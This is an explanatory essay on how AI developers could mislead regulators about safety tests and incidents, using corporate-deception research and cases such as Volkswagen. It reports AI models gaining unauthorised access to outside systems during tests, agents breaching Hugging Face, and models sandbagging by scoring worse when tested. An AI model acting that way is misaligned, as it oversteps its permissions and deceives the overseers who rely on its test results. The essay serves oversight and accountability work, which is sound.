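# How AI developers may deceive regulators about safety evaluations and incidents, and what can be done about it

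## What does a regulator know about an AI developer's safety tests and incidents, and what counts as deceiving it?

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, test their models for danger before and after release. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network), whether it tends to act against its instructions, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Developers publish some of the results in a document called a system card. They also learn of incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused harm, acted without authorisation, or came close to doing either.

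Regulators, meaning public authorities that can demand information from developers or sanction them, want to know about both safety tests and incidents. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some reporting. A White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents at once. It then put an official in charge of designing a process for disclosure (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). A company in that position could mislead a regulator, but it could also submit a wrong, late or thin report for honest reasons, and outsiders may not be able to tell which happened.

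### From the test to the regulator's desk

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 100 exercises in breaking into computer networks. In the first run, with little help, the model solves 12. The staff then give it better tools and more attempts, and it solves 41. Trying to bring out the most a model can do in this way is called elicitation. During the second run, the model also reaches a real server outside the test environment.

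If the model were on sale, an outsider could also find that out by running a similar test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators worked covertly and got past the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Outsiders can't run such a test on a model that only the developer's staff use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that user reports, press coverage and the scrutiny of competitors provide evidence about a released product, but that outsiders get evidence about an internal one only if the company chooses to disclose it.

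A developer may itself fail to notice an incident. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. It found the incidents by reviewing its records of more than 141,000 test runs (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026), a search it began after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar case. That search missed a set of transcripts. In August, while assembling material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The public record therefore includes only incidents that somebody both observed and disclosed, as Lemieux and Abouzeid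 acknowledge in *Deviant Machines* (2026).

Staff at the invented developer write the result down. The raw record is the transcript, the full log of what the model wrote and did, and staff also write memos and messages about it. Outsiders see these records only if the developer invites them. In July 2026, agents from an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let in two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, but they had only six days on the premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions. The Decoder reported that for a thorough inquiry METR would also want complete transcripts, the means to run the models and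 reproduce the behaviour, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data.

Managers then decide whether 41 out of 100 crosses the company's own line for a dangerous ability, and whether the contact with the outside server was an incident or a fault in the test set-up. Developers have mostly drawn these lines themselves, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits of compliance exist. Kwon and Casper observe that under the EU rules the developer also decides which changes to a model are "material" enough to call for a new assessment. Even where the law sets the threshold, people can reach different conclusions about whether the same event meets it. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while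 OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. To check such a decision, an outsider would need to see the discussion that led to it as well as the data.

The report leaves out most of the detail. As Kwon and Casper read them, California's and New York's laws require summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and neither law has a mechanism for independent verification. In the invented case, the authority might receive a single sentence about network attacks, which only the company's employees and any testers it has given access could check against the logs.

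The regulator can ask questions and compare developers' reports, but it still relies on what developers hand over. Much of what everyone else knows also comes from developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases of misbehaving AI agents from public sources, 21 of them from Anthropic's recent system cards. A developer that publishes nothing adds no cases to such a list, so the count doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave more than others. Sometimes the government receives the evidence directly but still gets the explanation from the company. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test failed to load the practice form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

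### Why regulators depend on the firms they regulate

Other industries had this problem long before AI. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) lists what a regulator has to know to write a sensible rule: how large and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what would reduce it, and what the reduction would cost. A firm learns most of this in the ordinary course of business, from its own tests and from customer and worker complaints. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about those of vinyl chloride, decades before the government did.

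A regulator can try to investigate for itself, but this is usually slow and expensive. When David Kessler headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wanted to regulate tobacco, he asked the agency's chemists to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. They tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, working almost around the clock, and found nothing useful. They spent weeks more looking for particles of mica, a possible trace of added nicotine, and again found nothing useful. Kessler found far better information inside the industry.

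The authority also cannot simply order firms to talk, because it needs a legal power to do so. The FDA had no general subpoena power in the tobacco case. Even where the power exists, a determined firm can delay a demand by taking it through several stages of review. The authority must also know what to ask for, which is a harder limit and the one that matters most for AI. Firms tend to answer only the question they are asked. A regulator that asked the invented developer for "the result of the network test" might get the 12. To get the 41, it would have to know or guess that there had been a second run.

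Firms also have reasons to keep quiet. They lose almost nothing by staying silent, whereas information, once given, cannot be taken back and may help the regulator justify stricter rules for the whole industry. Coglianese and colleagues model this as a game between two firms. Each does best if both stay silent, but a firm that expects the other to talk does better to talk as well. Both stay silent when their payoffs are equal, but silence breaks down when the payoffs differ, for instance when one firm could comply with a new rule more cheaply than its rival and so would gain from disclosing. Anthropic's search of its files after OpenAI's disclosure somewhat resembles this pattern, though one case is weak evidence of motive. Coglianese and colleagues acknowledge that firms in their model either disclose truthfully and in full or say nothing, so the model can explain why a regulator hears too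 little but does not cover false disclosures.

Regulators depend on companies more in frontier AI, the development of the most capable models, than in most of these older cases. The FDA could at least buy cigarettes. An AI regulator can buy access to the public chatbot, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Almost no one could rebuild such a system to check a claim about it, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Kwon and Casper contrast AI, where the main duties begin at release, with nuclear power, where government inspectors sit on site with live monitoring data, and with drugs, where companies must submit trial protocols and results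 before and during testing.

The science of safety testing is also weak. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in use, so even an honest report may not match what happens later, and an authority cannot easily catch a false claim by waiting for events to contradict it. Checking falls largely to the companies or to evaluators under contract to test the finished product, an arrangement that *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) criticises. This may get worse, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that non-public information will become more important, partly because developers may publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping people who want to break them.

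Some information about incidents comes from outside the developer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users, victims and others who know of an incident among those who can report it. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents partly from developers and partly from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. A developer that wants to deceive a regulator can use one of two strategies, depending on whether outsiders also have the information.

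### What counts as deception

*Harming by Deceit* (Meyer and Choo, 2023), a study of corporate misconduct, takes its definition of deception from *Defining deception* (Masip, Garrido and Herrero, 2004). Under this definition, a person deceives by deliberately manipulating information, in words or by other means, to create or maintain in someone else "a belief that the communicator himself or herself considers false". The attempt need not succeed. A case must have all three elements of the definition: intent, manipulation of information, and a false belief as the aim of the manipulation.

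Intent is the difficult element, because a company has no single mind. Meyer and Choo treat talk of a deceiving organisation as shorthand for the conduct of its members under its culture and governance. Suppose that, in the chain described above, the test engineer knows about the 41, a manager deliberately passes only the 12 upwards, and the executive who signs the report believes the 12. Only the manager has deceived, but the authority ends up with the same false belief as if both had.

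Manipulation takes three forms. In concealment, the writer withholds information, for instance by reporting the 12 and omitting the second run so that the authority will take 12 for the most the model can do. Equivocation is deliberate ambiguity. The writer might say that the model "solved a minority of exercises under varying conditions", which is true of both 12 and 41, because a reader will picture the weaker model. In falsification, the writer states what he knows to be untrue, for instance that no run left the test environment, after reading the log of the contact with the server. Manipulation can also be nonverbal. Volkswagen deceived regulators with devices that changed the performance of its diesel engines during emissions tests.

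The third element concerns what the deceiver thinks. If the writer of a false report believes it, the report is an error. Anthropic announced three incidents in July 2026 when there had been four, but nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at the company knew of the fourth. The company also attributed the original breaches to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. That is the company's own account, but an error that its author finds, corrects and publishes is poor evidence of an intent to mislead.

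If a model misleads its testers, the company's report to a regulator can be false without the company knowing, which is different from the company misleading the regulator. For example, a model may perform worse in tests than elsewhere, a pattern that researchers have seen in experiments and call sandbagging.

Honest disagreement is not deception either, even when the company is wrong. After the GAO's tests, Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, but it stood by its finding that ChatGPT had ultimately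 provided information that could be used in an attack. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model and reported more refusals, a result the GAO did not independently verify. A company making such objections would be deceiving only if it privately accepted the finding it disputed.

Confidentiality is harder to classify, because concealment and lawful secrecy both leave information out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to keep training data secret, such as intellectual property and security, but adds that this secrecy can also hide bad practice. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, likewise find both risks and benefits in disclosing what internal models can do and how companies use them. The GAO itself withheld the prompts that had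 defeated the safeguards. A useful test is whether the reader knows that something is missing. An omission may well create a false belief if the report still looks complete. A visible redaction creates no false belief about the text it covers, particularly when an outside party has seen the original and can vouch for the cut, as METR did.

Similarly, a company that reports late deceives the authority if it holds the report back so that the authority will go on believing that nothing happened. If it misses the deadline because it is still establishing the facts, it may have broken a rule and may deserve a penalty, but it has not deceived anyone.

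The definition does not cover a developer that avoids generating awkward information in the first place, as Coglianese and colleagues observe a firm may prefer to do. If the invented developer had never made the second run, it could have reported the 12 without hiding a result or stating anything it believed to be false. The authority would know just as little about the model, and it would need a rule about which tests the developer has to run, because a prohibition on deception would not help.

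## What are the two strategies by which companies deceive, and how common is each?

Meyer and Choo distinguish two strategies of corporate deception. A company sows doubt when it contests information that outsiders hold, and it exploits trust when it hides, blurs or falsifies information that it alone holds. They looked for both strategies in 80 heavily punished cases of corporate misconduct in the United States between 2000 and 2020, and found at least one of them in 48 cases. In 39 of those 48, the company had exploited trust.

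### Contested and controlled information

Meyer and Choo call information contested when credible people outside the company also have it, and controlled when outsiders have no access to it. If outsiders have already published evidence that a product is dangerous, the company gains little by keeping quiet, but it can attack the evidence, pay for research that points the other way, or try to turn the debate to another subject. A company that alone knows of the danger has no reason to start a debate, and does best if researchers, journalists and regulators never think to look for it.

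The difference also affects how a regulator finds out about the deception. When a company and scientists contradict each other in public, the regulator knows that at least one of them is wrong. When a company controls the information, the regulator gets no such warning. In most of the cases of exploited trust that Meyer and Choo studied, the deception went undetected for a long time.

The tobacco industry is the standard example of sowing doubt. Independent researchers were drawing attention to the health risks of smoking, so the companies could not keep the subject quiet. According to Meyer and Choo, they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which attacked serious research and promoted junk science. They also misrepresented findings and bribed researchers to publish studies that suited them. (A company need not bribe anyone, since it can also mislead by publicising only the honest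 studies that happen to favour it.)

But the tobacco companies also controlled information. As early as the 1950s, their own scientists found in experiments that smoking causes cancer, and the companies did not tell the public. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper on outside scrutiny of AI developers, says the concealment and fraudulent safety claims lasted about fifty years. The two strategies supported each other, since a tobacco company could hardly have told smokers that the science was unsettled if newspapers had printed the results of the company's own experiments. The labels "contested" and "controlled" therefore fit particular pieces of information better than whole companies.

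Volkswagen turned contested information into controlled information. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) could test the company's diesel cars instead of taking its word for how much they polluted. Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A regulator that reads a company's report knows it is relying on the company's word, but these agencies believed they were checking for themselves when the company had in effect fixed the result in advance.

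Volkswagen had this control only under test conditions, and it was caught because the cars' emissions could be measured accurately outside the laboratory. A team from West Virginia University and a non-governmental organisation, the International Council on Clean Transportation, first questioned the emissions, and the EPA and CARB then began to investigate. In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained the software, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts. (Meyer and Choo mistakenly date the scandal to 2020.) The software was in nearly half a million diesel vehicles, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress. Within days the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such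 devices. It would no longer rely only on laboratory tests, as the trade association NACS reported in *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015).

Most information falls between the controlled and contested extremes. Regulators can often get it from someone other than the company, but only at a high cost. Meyer and Choo accept this and suggest that one could treat controlled information as an extreme case of contested information, in which one company is the dominant and trusted source. In AI, information about a public chatbot is closer to the contested end, while information about a model that only the developer's staff use is closer to the controlled end.

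### How Meyer and Choo chose and coded their cases

The cases come from Violation Tracker, a database of violations that US federal agencies and the Justice Department have resolved since 2000. Good Jobs First, a non-governmental organisation, created it. Meyer and Choo used the June 2021 version, which contained 490,309 cases with penalties totalling $669 billion. They took the ten cases with the highest penalties from each of the database's eight types of offence. These eighty cases account for $236 billion, or 35% of all the penalties.

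Two research assistants classified each case from the documents the agencies had published about it, typically consent orders, settlement agreements and long press releases. The two authors reviewed every classification, and all four settled disagreements by discussion. If the documents did not contain clear evidence of deception, the team recorded the evidence as insufficient and did not count the case. The article gives no figure for how often the coders agreed.

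Meyer and Choo took the concept of "epistemic malevolence" from philosophy, where Baehr's *Epistemic Malevolence* (2010) argues that the moral vice of malevolence has an intellectual counterpart. By their definition, a company has this vice if it is disposed to harm others by deceiving them. They counted an act of deception only if the people deceived then made decisions that led to material harm, such as financial loss or injury.

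Merrill Lynch met this condition. The bank regularly told investors that the borrowers behind its mortgage securities were likely to repay, although its own checks of sample loans had found serious defects in a significant number of them, as many as 55% in one pool. Investors bought the securities and lost billions of dollars. American Electric Power, which exceeded its emission limits and then tried to deceive regulators to avoid penalties, did not meet the condition. The published documents show no further harm from the deception, so Meyer and Choo treated the case as a mere cover-up and excluded it.

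Toyota was harder to classify because the case had two stages. Some of its cars had accelerator pedals that could stick or catch on the floor mat, which was a fault but not a deception. After discovering the fault, Toyota made misleading statements to consumers and gave inaccurate facts to members of Congress. Drivers could have taken precautions if they had known about the fault, so Meyer and Choo counted the second stage, for which Toyota paid $1.2 billion in 2014.

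They found an act of harmful deception in 48 of the 80 cases (60%). To judge whether each act reflected a lasting disposition or could have been a single lapse, they looked for two signs: that several people had taken part over an extended period, and that the authorities had penalised the company more than once for the same category of misconduct. Both signs were present in 45 of the 48 cases, so 56% of the whole sample showed strong signs of a disposition to deceive.

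The evidence for a disposition is weaker than it looks from these numbers, and Meyer and Choo call it only indicative. A scheme that attracts one of the ten largest penalties of its type has usually gone on for a while and involved several people. A large company can also receive two penalties in the same category that did not both involve deception. Nearly every case passed the test, so it did little to separate habitual deceivers from the rest.

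Companies exploited trust in 39 of the 48 cases (81%) and sowed doubt in the other 9 (19%). The cases of exploited trust came from ten industries, including 15 from financial services and 7 each from the motor and pharmaceutical industries. Companies concealed information in 36 cases, falsified it in 19 and obfuscated it in 12. Some cases involved more than one of these techniques.

Two pharmaceutical companies misled people about medicines, partly through material that looked educational or scientific, but Meyer and Choo classified the cases differently because of what outsiders knew. Purdue Pharma used illegal kickbacks and supposedly educational activities to obscure the risks of opioids. Meyer and Choo classified this as sowing doubt, because independent studies had already shown that opioids were addictive. GlaxoSmithKline helped prepare and distribute a journal article that misreported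 a clinical trial, claiming that the drug Paxil had worked against depression in minors when the trial had failed to show this. Meyer and Choo classified this as exploiting trust, presumably because the company controlled the trial data.

### How much weight the 81% can bear

Meyer and Choo warn that their sample cannot show how common harmful deception is among companies in general. The sample also cannot show how common each strategy is among companies in general.

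The coders identified each company's strategy by asking who controlled the information, so the data cannot test the theory's central idea that this control determines the strategy. In borderline cases, Meyer and Choo classified information as controlled if the company was dominant enough as a source to deceive outsiders and do significant harm. But all 48 cases already involved harmful deception, so a very successful campaign of doubt might have been classified as control. This would make the share of cases attributed to exploiting trust too high.

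The sample also contains only misconduct that the authorities detected and punished, which could bias the split in either direction. Exploited trust is harder to notice, so many such cases are probably missing, and the true share could be higher than 81%. But sowing doubt is harder to punish. A company that disputes a study can usually claim that it honestly disagrees with the science, and if its campaign succeeds, the regulator may never impose a penalty. The database also begins in 2000, whereas the tobacco industry's campaign began in the 1950s. Nobody knows how many cases of either kind are missing, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

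Even the recorded cases partly reflect where the authorities were looking. *ORGANIZATIONAL WRONGDOING AS THE "FOUNDATIONAL" GRAND CHALLENGE*, an academic study of misconduct, observes that it is difficult or impossible to tell whether a rise in reported cases comes from more wrongdoing or from more attention to it. US authorities watched banks closely after the 2008 financial crisis, which may help to explain the 15 cases from financial services. American law also requires companies to disclose a lot to investors, so silence can be an offence. A country with fewer such duties might record fewer cases of exploited trust even if its companies behaved in the same way. The American sample therefore probably overstates how often companies elsewhere exploit trust, or at least how often they are punished for it.

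The victims were also often customers or investors, who can rarely check what a company tells them. A regulator with inspectors, laboratories and legal powers has more information of its own, so companies that want to deceive regulators may need to sow doubt more often than the 81% suggests. This difference is probably smaller for frontier AI, where regulators depend on developers for almost as much of their information as customers do.

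Excluding cover-ups, on the other hand, probably lowered the share of cases that exploited trust. This matters particularly for incident reports, because companies have an obvious motive to deceive regulators about harm they have already caused, as American Electric Power tried to do, and they usually control the information about it. The study would not have counted an AI developer that hid an incident only to escape a fine. It could have counted one that hid an incident if people kept using a dangerous model as a result, as it counted Toyota.

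Finally, the coders had to infer intent from documents written by the prosecuting agencies, which have a better chance of winning a large penalty if they can show that the misconduct was deliberate. Meyer and Choo acknowledge that the agencies may have claimed companies knew things they did not, in which case the 60% is too high. The effect on the split is less clear. With hindsight, an agency can easily describe a missing fact as a concealed one, even if the staff at the time did not understand its importance. Some of the 39 cases of exploited trust could therefore be honest mistakes. An honest mistake is less likely where a company publicly disputed findings that it had every opportunity to read.

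The two strategies would be equally common, at 24 cases each, only if 15 of the 39 cases coded as exploiting trust belonged under the other strategy. Cases missing from the database could change the result more easily. The study is good evidence that exploiting trust was the more common strategy among the most heavily punished American cases. It does not justify applying a four-to-one ratio to companies in general, and still less to AI developers, which it did not set out to study.

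### A different remedy for each strategy

Meyer and Choo conclude that regulators need to respond differently to the two strategies. They recommend that regulators counter the sowing of doubt by strengthening sources of information that do not depend on the company. Regulators can do this by encouraging independent research and working with academics, the media and non-governmental organisations.

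This does not work in the same way against exploiting trust, because independent experts lack the data they would need to find the harm. The regulator has difficulty establishing that the company is deceiving anyone at all. To do so, it needs accurate information from inside the company, and Meyer and Choo regard access to that information as the main bottleneck. They want regulators to be more active in enforcing transparency standards and opening up information that companies monopolise.

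So they pair sowing doubt with independent information providers, and exploiting trust with access to company information and proof of deception. The Volkswagen case does not fit this pairing neatly. Volkswagen exploited trust, but outside researchers were able to raise the alarm without seeing the company's files because they had access to its cars. An independent tester with access to an AI developer's models, including unreleased ones, might similarly catch the developer exploiting trust. Proof of deception could also help against a campaign of doubt, since a company would find it hard to keep disputing a finding once its own memos had shown that it accepted the finding.

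The pairing is best treated as advice on where to start, because it rests on reasoning about who has the information, and the study did not measure whether either remedy works. Meyer and Choo write that researchers have done little work on preventing this kind of deception.

They also suggest that exploiting trust may be becoming more common as regulators turn their attention to technology companies, but they call their evidence anecdotal, and a handful of examples cannot establish a trend. In one example, Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), alleged that the company had hidden internal research showing that some of its services could be dangerous for children. The company disputed her account. If true, her allegation would be a clear case of exploiting trust, since the research was the company's own.

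### From older industries to AI developers

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to argue that AI developers often control how people produce and share information about risks, and that they may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* also predicts that developers will face incentive problems similar to those of tobacco companies. Both papers argue by analogy from what companies did when they had similar incentives, so separate evidence is needed to show that any AI developer has done the same.

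Ezell and Bucknall classify the practices by what the company does to the information. A company can influence what research people conduct and how (information generation), control who sees the results inside and outside the company (information visibility), shape how much people trust the evidence (perceived credibility), or avoid or limit its recognition of a risk (information acknowledgement). The table below compares each practice with the two strategies, using invented examples.

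| Practice | Sowing doubt about what outsiders know | Exploiting trust in what only the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Information generation | Paying for weak studies to counter an outsider's finding | Designing a weak test and presenting the result as the most the model can do |
| Information visibility | Publicising only the outside studies that favour the company | Leaving a worrying test run out of a report |
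| Perceived credibility | Attacking an outside tester's methods while privately accepting the finding | Describing a check by the company's own staff as independent |
| Information acknowledgement | Denying a published risk that the company privately accepts | Telling a regulator that no risk has come to light when staff have found one |

Control of visibility mostly serves to exploit trust, and attacks on credibility mostly serve to sow doubt. The other two practices, influence over what research takes place and acknowledgement of risks, can serve either strategy but may also involve no deception. For example, a developer may never run a test a second time, or may play down a risk in good faith.

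A company can also move information from one category to the other by controlling who sees it. If a developer gives an outside tester access on condition that the tester publishes nothing without permission, the tester has the information, but the regulator and the public still depend on the company for it. Who sees information inside the company matters too, because an investigator will find it harder to show who intended to deceive if staff kept a bad result from the executive who signed the report.

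The two classifications differ because they serve different purposes. Meyer and Choo classify only deliberate deception, according to who holds the information. Ezell and Bucknall include any practice that can make risks harder to see or manage. Their list is more useful for drafting rules, since a rule can require a developer to run a test or keep a record without anyone having to prove what the developer believed. It is less useful as grounds for an accusation, because an honest company could do several of the things on it.

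To reduce these practices or their effects, Ezell and Bucknall set out seven types of policy: improving scientific oversight, changing the rules on liability and immunity, having outsiders assess risks, limiting confidentiality protections, protecting whistleblowers and others who report risks, expanding legal privileges, and requiring companies to carry out experiments. Some of these could conflict. Limiting confidentiality would give outsiders access to more of a company's files, while a wider legal privilege would keep some files closed if it covered the company's critical studies of its own products. The hope is that this protection would make the company more willing to do such studies.

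## How could a developer mislead a regulator about its safety evaluations?

A developer plans its own safety evaluations, runs them, decides whether the model has passed and writes the report. At each stage, it can mislead a regulator without stating a false number, through choices that also have innocent explanations. To tell whether a choice was honest, the regulator usually has to find out what the staff knew when they made it.

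### Which risks the developer tests

Suppose the invented developer suspects that its model is good at manipulating people as well as breaking into computer networks. It could leave manipulation out of its test plan and send the regulator a long, accurate report on its 100 network-attack exercises. It would be deceiving the regulator if it presented that report as a full account of the model's dangers while believing it incomplete, though skipping the test is not in itself deception.

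Safety evaluations often have gaps in coverage. Seven experts graded the safety practices of nine developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. One reviewer criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and found no discussion of how companies choose the risks they test. None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures how much difference a model makes by having some people attempt a task with its help and others without it. Meta had left out tests of manipulation, and xAI had published no data on whether its model could do AI research.

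A developer may leave out a test because it is difficult to run. Uplift trials need recruits, supervision and time, and some risks have no agreed test method. The company's planning documents could help a regulator decide whether the developer left out a test to hide a risk. If staff ranked manipulation among the most serious risks and a manager cancelled the test after a worrying trial run, the omission looks deliberate. If nobody at the company had thought of the risk, the developer may have been careless, but it was not hiding anything.

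### How hard the testers try

Testers also have to decide how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of independent attempts. The probability that it fails ten in a row is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Both figures are accurate, but a developer that wanted the model to look weak could report only the 20%.

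The more relevant figure depends on the danger. Someone breaking into a network can often try again with little effort and can see at once when an attempt has worked, so 89% describes the threat better. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may need weeks for each attempt and may not know which of ten answers to trust, so 20% describes that threat better. A regulator therefore needs to know how many attempts the model had and whether a real user could pick out the successful one.

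If the 20% is an average over many tasks, the regulator can't work out the second figure from it. Suppose the model solves an average of 20 out of 100 exercises per run. If it has a one-in-five chance on every exercise, ten attempts at each will solve about 89 of them. If it always solves the same 20 and never the other 80, ten attempts will still solve only 20. The regulator needs the results for each exercise to tell which case applies.

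Even an honest tester can miss a dangerous ability by trying too few times. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of 25%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Giving a model more attempts at each task can greatly raise its score. In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Google DeepMind published the higher score itself, which suggests it did not intend to hide it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their models a single attempt at similar tasks.

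A model's score also depends on the tools and preparation used in testing. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's tests of hacking ability with better elicitation, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta correctly concluded that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but its tests had not justified that conclusion. These examples show that a developer's score can be far too low, but not how often this happens, because they are striking cases rather than a random sample. They also come from older models.

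Weak elicitation often has ordinary causes, such as a model stopping early, a tool breaking, or a correct answer being in the wrong format. A regulator could compare the effort a company put into its safety tests with the effort it put into the benchmarks it advertises. If a developer gives its model many attempts and good tools when the score will help sales, but one attempt and no tools when the score might delay a launch, it evidently knows how to get better results. Stronger evidence would be a higher score in the company's own files, like the 41 exercises that the invented developer's model solved on its second run.

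A developer could also make a model underperform on chosen tests. Like Volkswagen's software, this would mislead even a regulator that ran the test itself, because the regulator would get the same low score. None of the complaints described below alleges that a developer did this. Ordinary safety training can also lower scores without any intent to deceive, since a model that refuses to help with an attack will score badly on a test of whether it can carry one out. Leading developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse, and the Future of Life Institute credits them with doing so.

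### Which version they test

A regulator usually wants to know about the model people are using, but the developer may have tested an earlier one. Developers keep changing a model until release and often afterwards, so some mismatch is normal. A developer can exploit this by testing a weaker version and letting the regulator assume the results apply to the stronger one.

The watchdog group The Midas Project suspects that something like this happened at Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's own account of several such disputes, reports that the updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material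 increase in performance". A Google spokesperson told the group that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had conducted additional evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, as Google calls its system cards. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The timing and the jump in the score make this plausible but don't prove it, because a company can also raise a model's score by letting it work longer on each question. Google could settle the matter with a record of which model files it had tested and which it had put into service on 12 February. If the files differed, a regulator would still have to find out whether the spokesperson knew.

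Safety reports can also leave out the period when only a company's own staff are using a model. A report published at release could be accurate about the product without covering how safe the model was during that time. Of the developers in the Future of Life Institute's review, only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to internal use. It disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Readers of the other developers' reports can't tell whether the same was true of their models.

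### Where the pass mark sits

A test score means little unless the developer has said what score would be dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests of its o3 model, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that the model had not crossed its risk threshold, but did not say what results would have shown that it had. Google DeepMind supported a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with the results of six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion was based on.

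If a developer is vague about what test score would count as dangerous, it can reach the conclusion it wants after seeing the score. The threshold may be vague because the science is uncertain. Nobody knows exactly how many correct answers on a biology test would show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that safety frameworks still rarely contained numerical thresholds.

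xAI did set a number. In August 2025, it published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater for a model that acts on its own than for a chatbot. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the model would have been under the limit only if it had lied 49% of the time.)

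Some honest scores will fall just below any limit, but suspicion would be stronger if xAI's records showed that staff had repeated the test until the model passed or had trained it specifically to pass. Outsiders could see the coding model's breach because xAI had published both the limit and the score. A company that publishes both may deserve criticism for breaking its promise, but it has not hidden the breach.

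Developers can also change the standard they are judged against. In February 2026, Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In this version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

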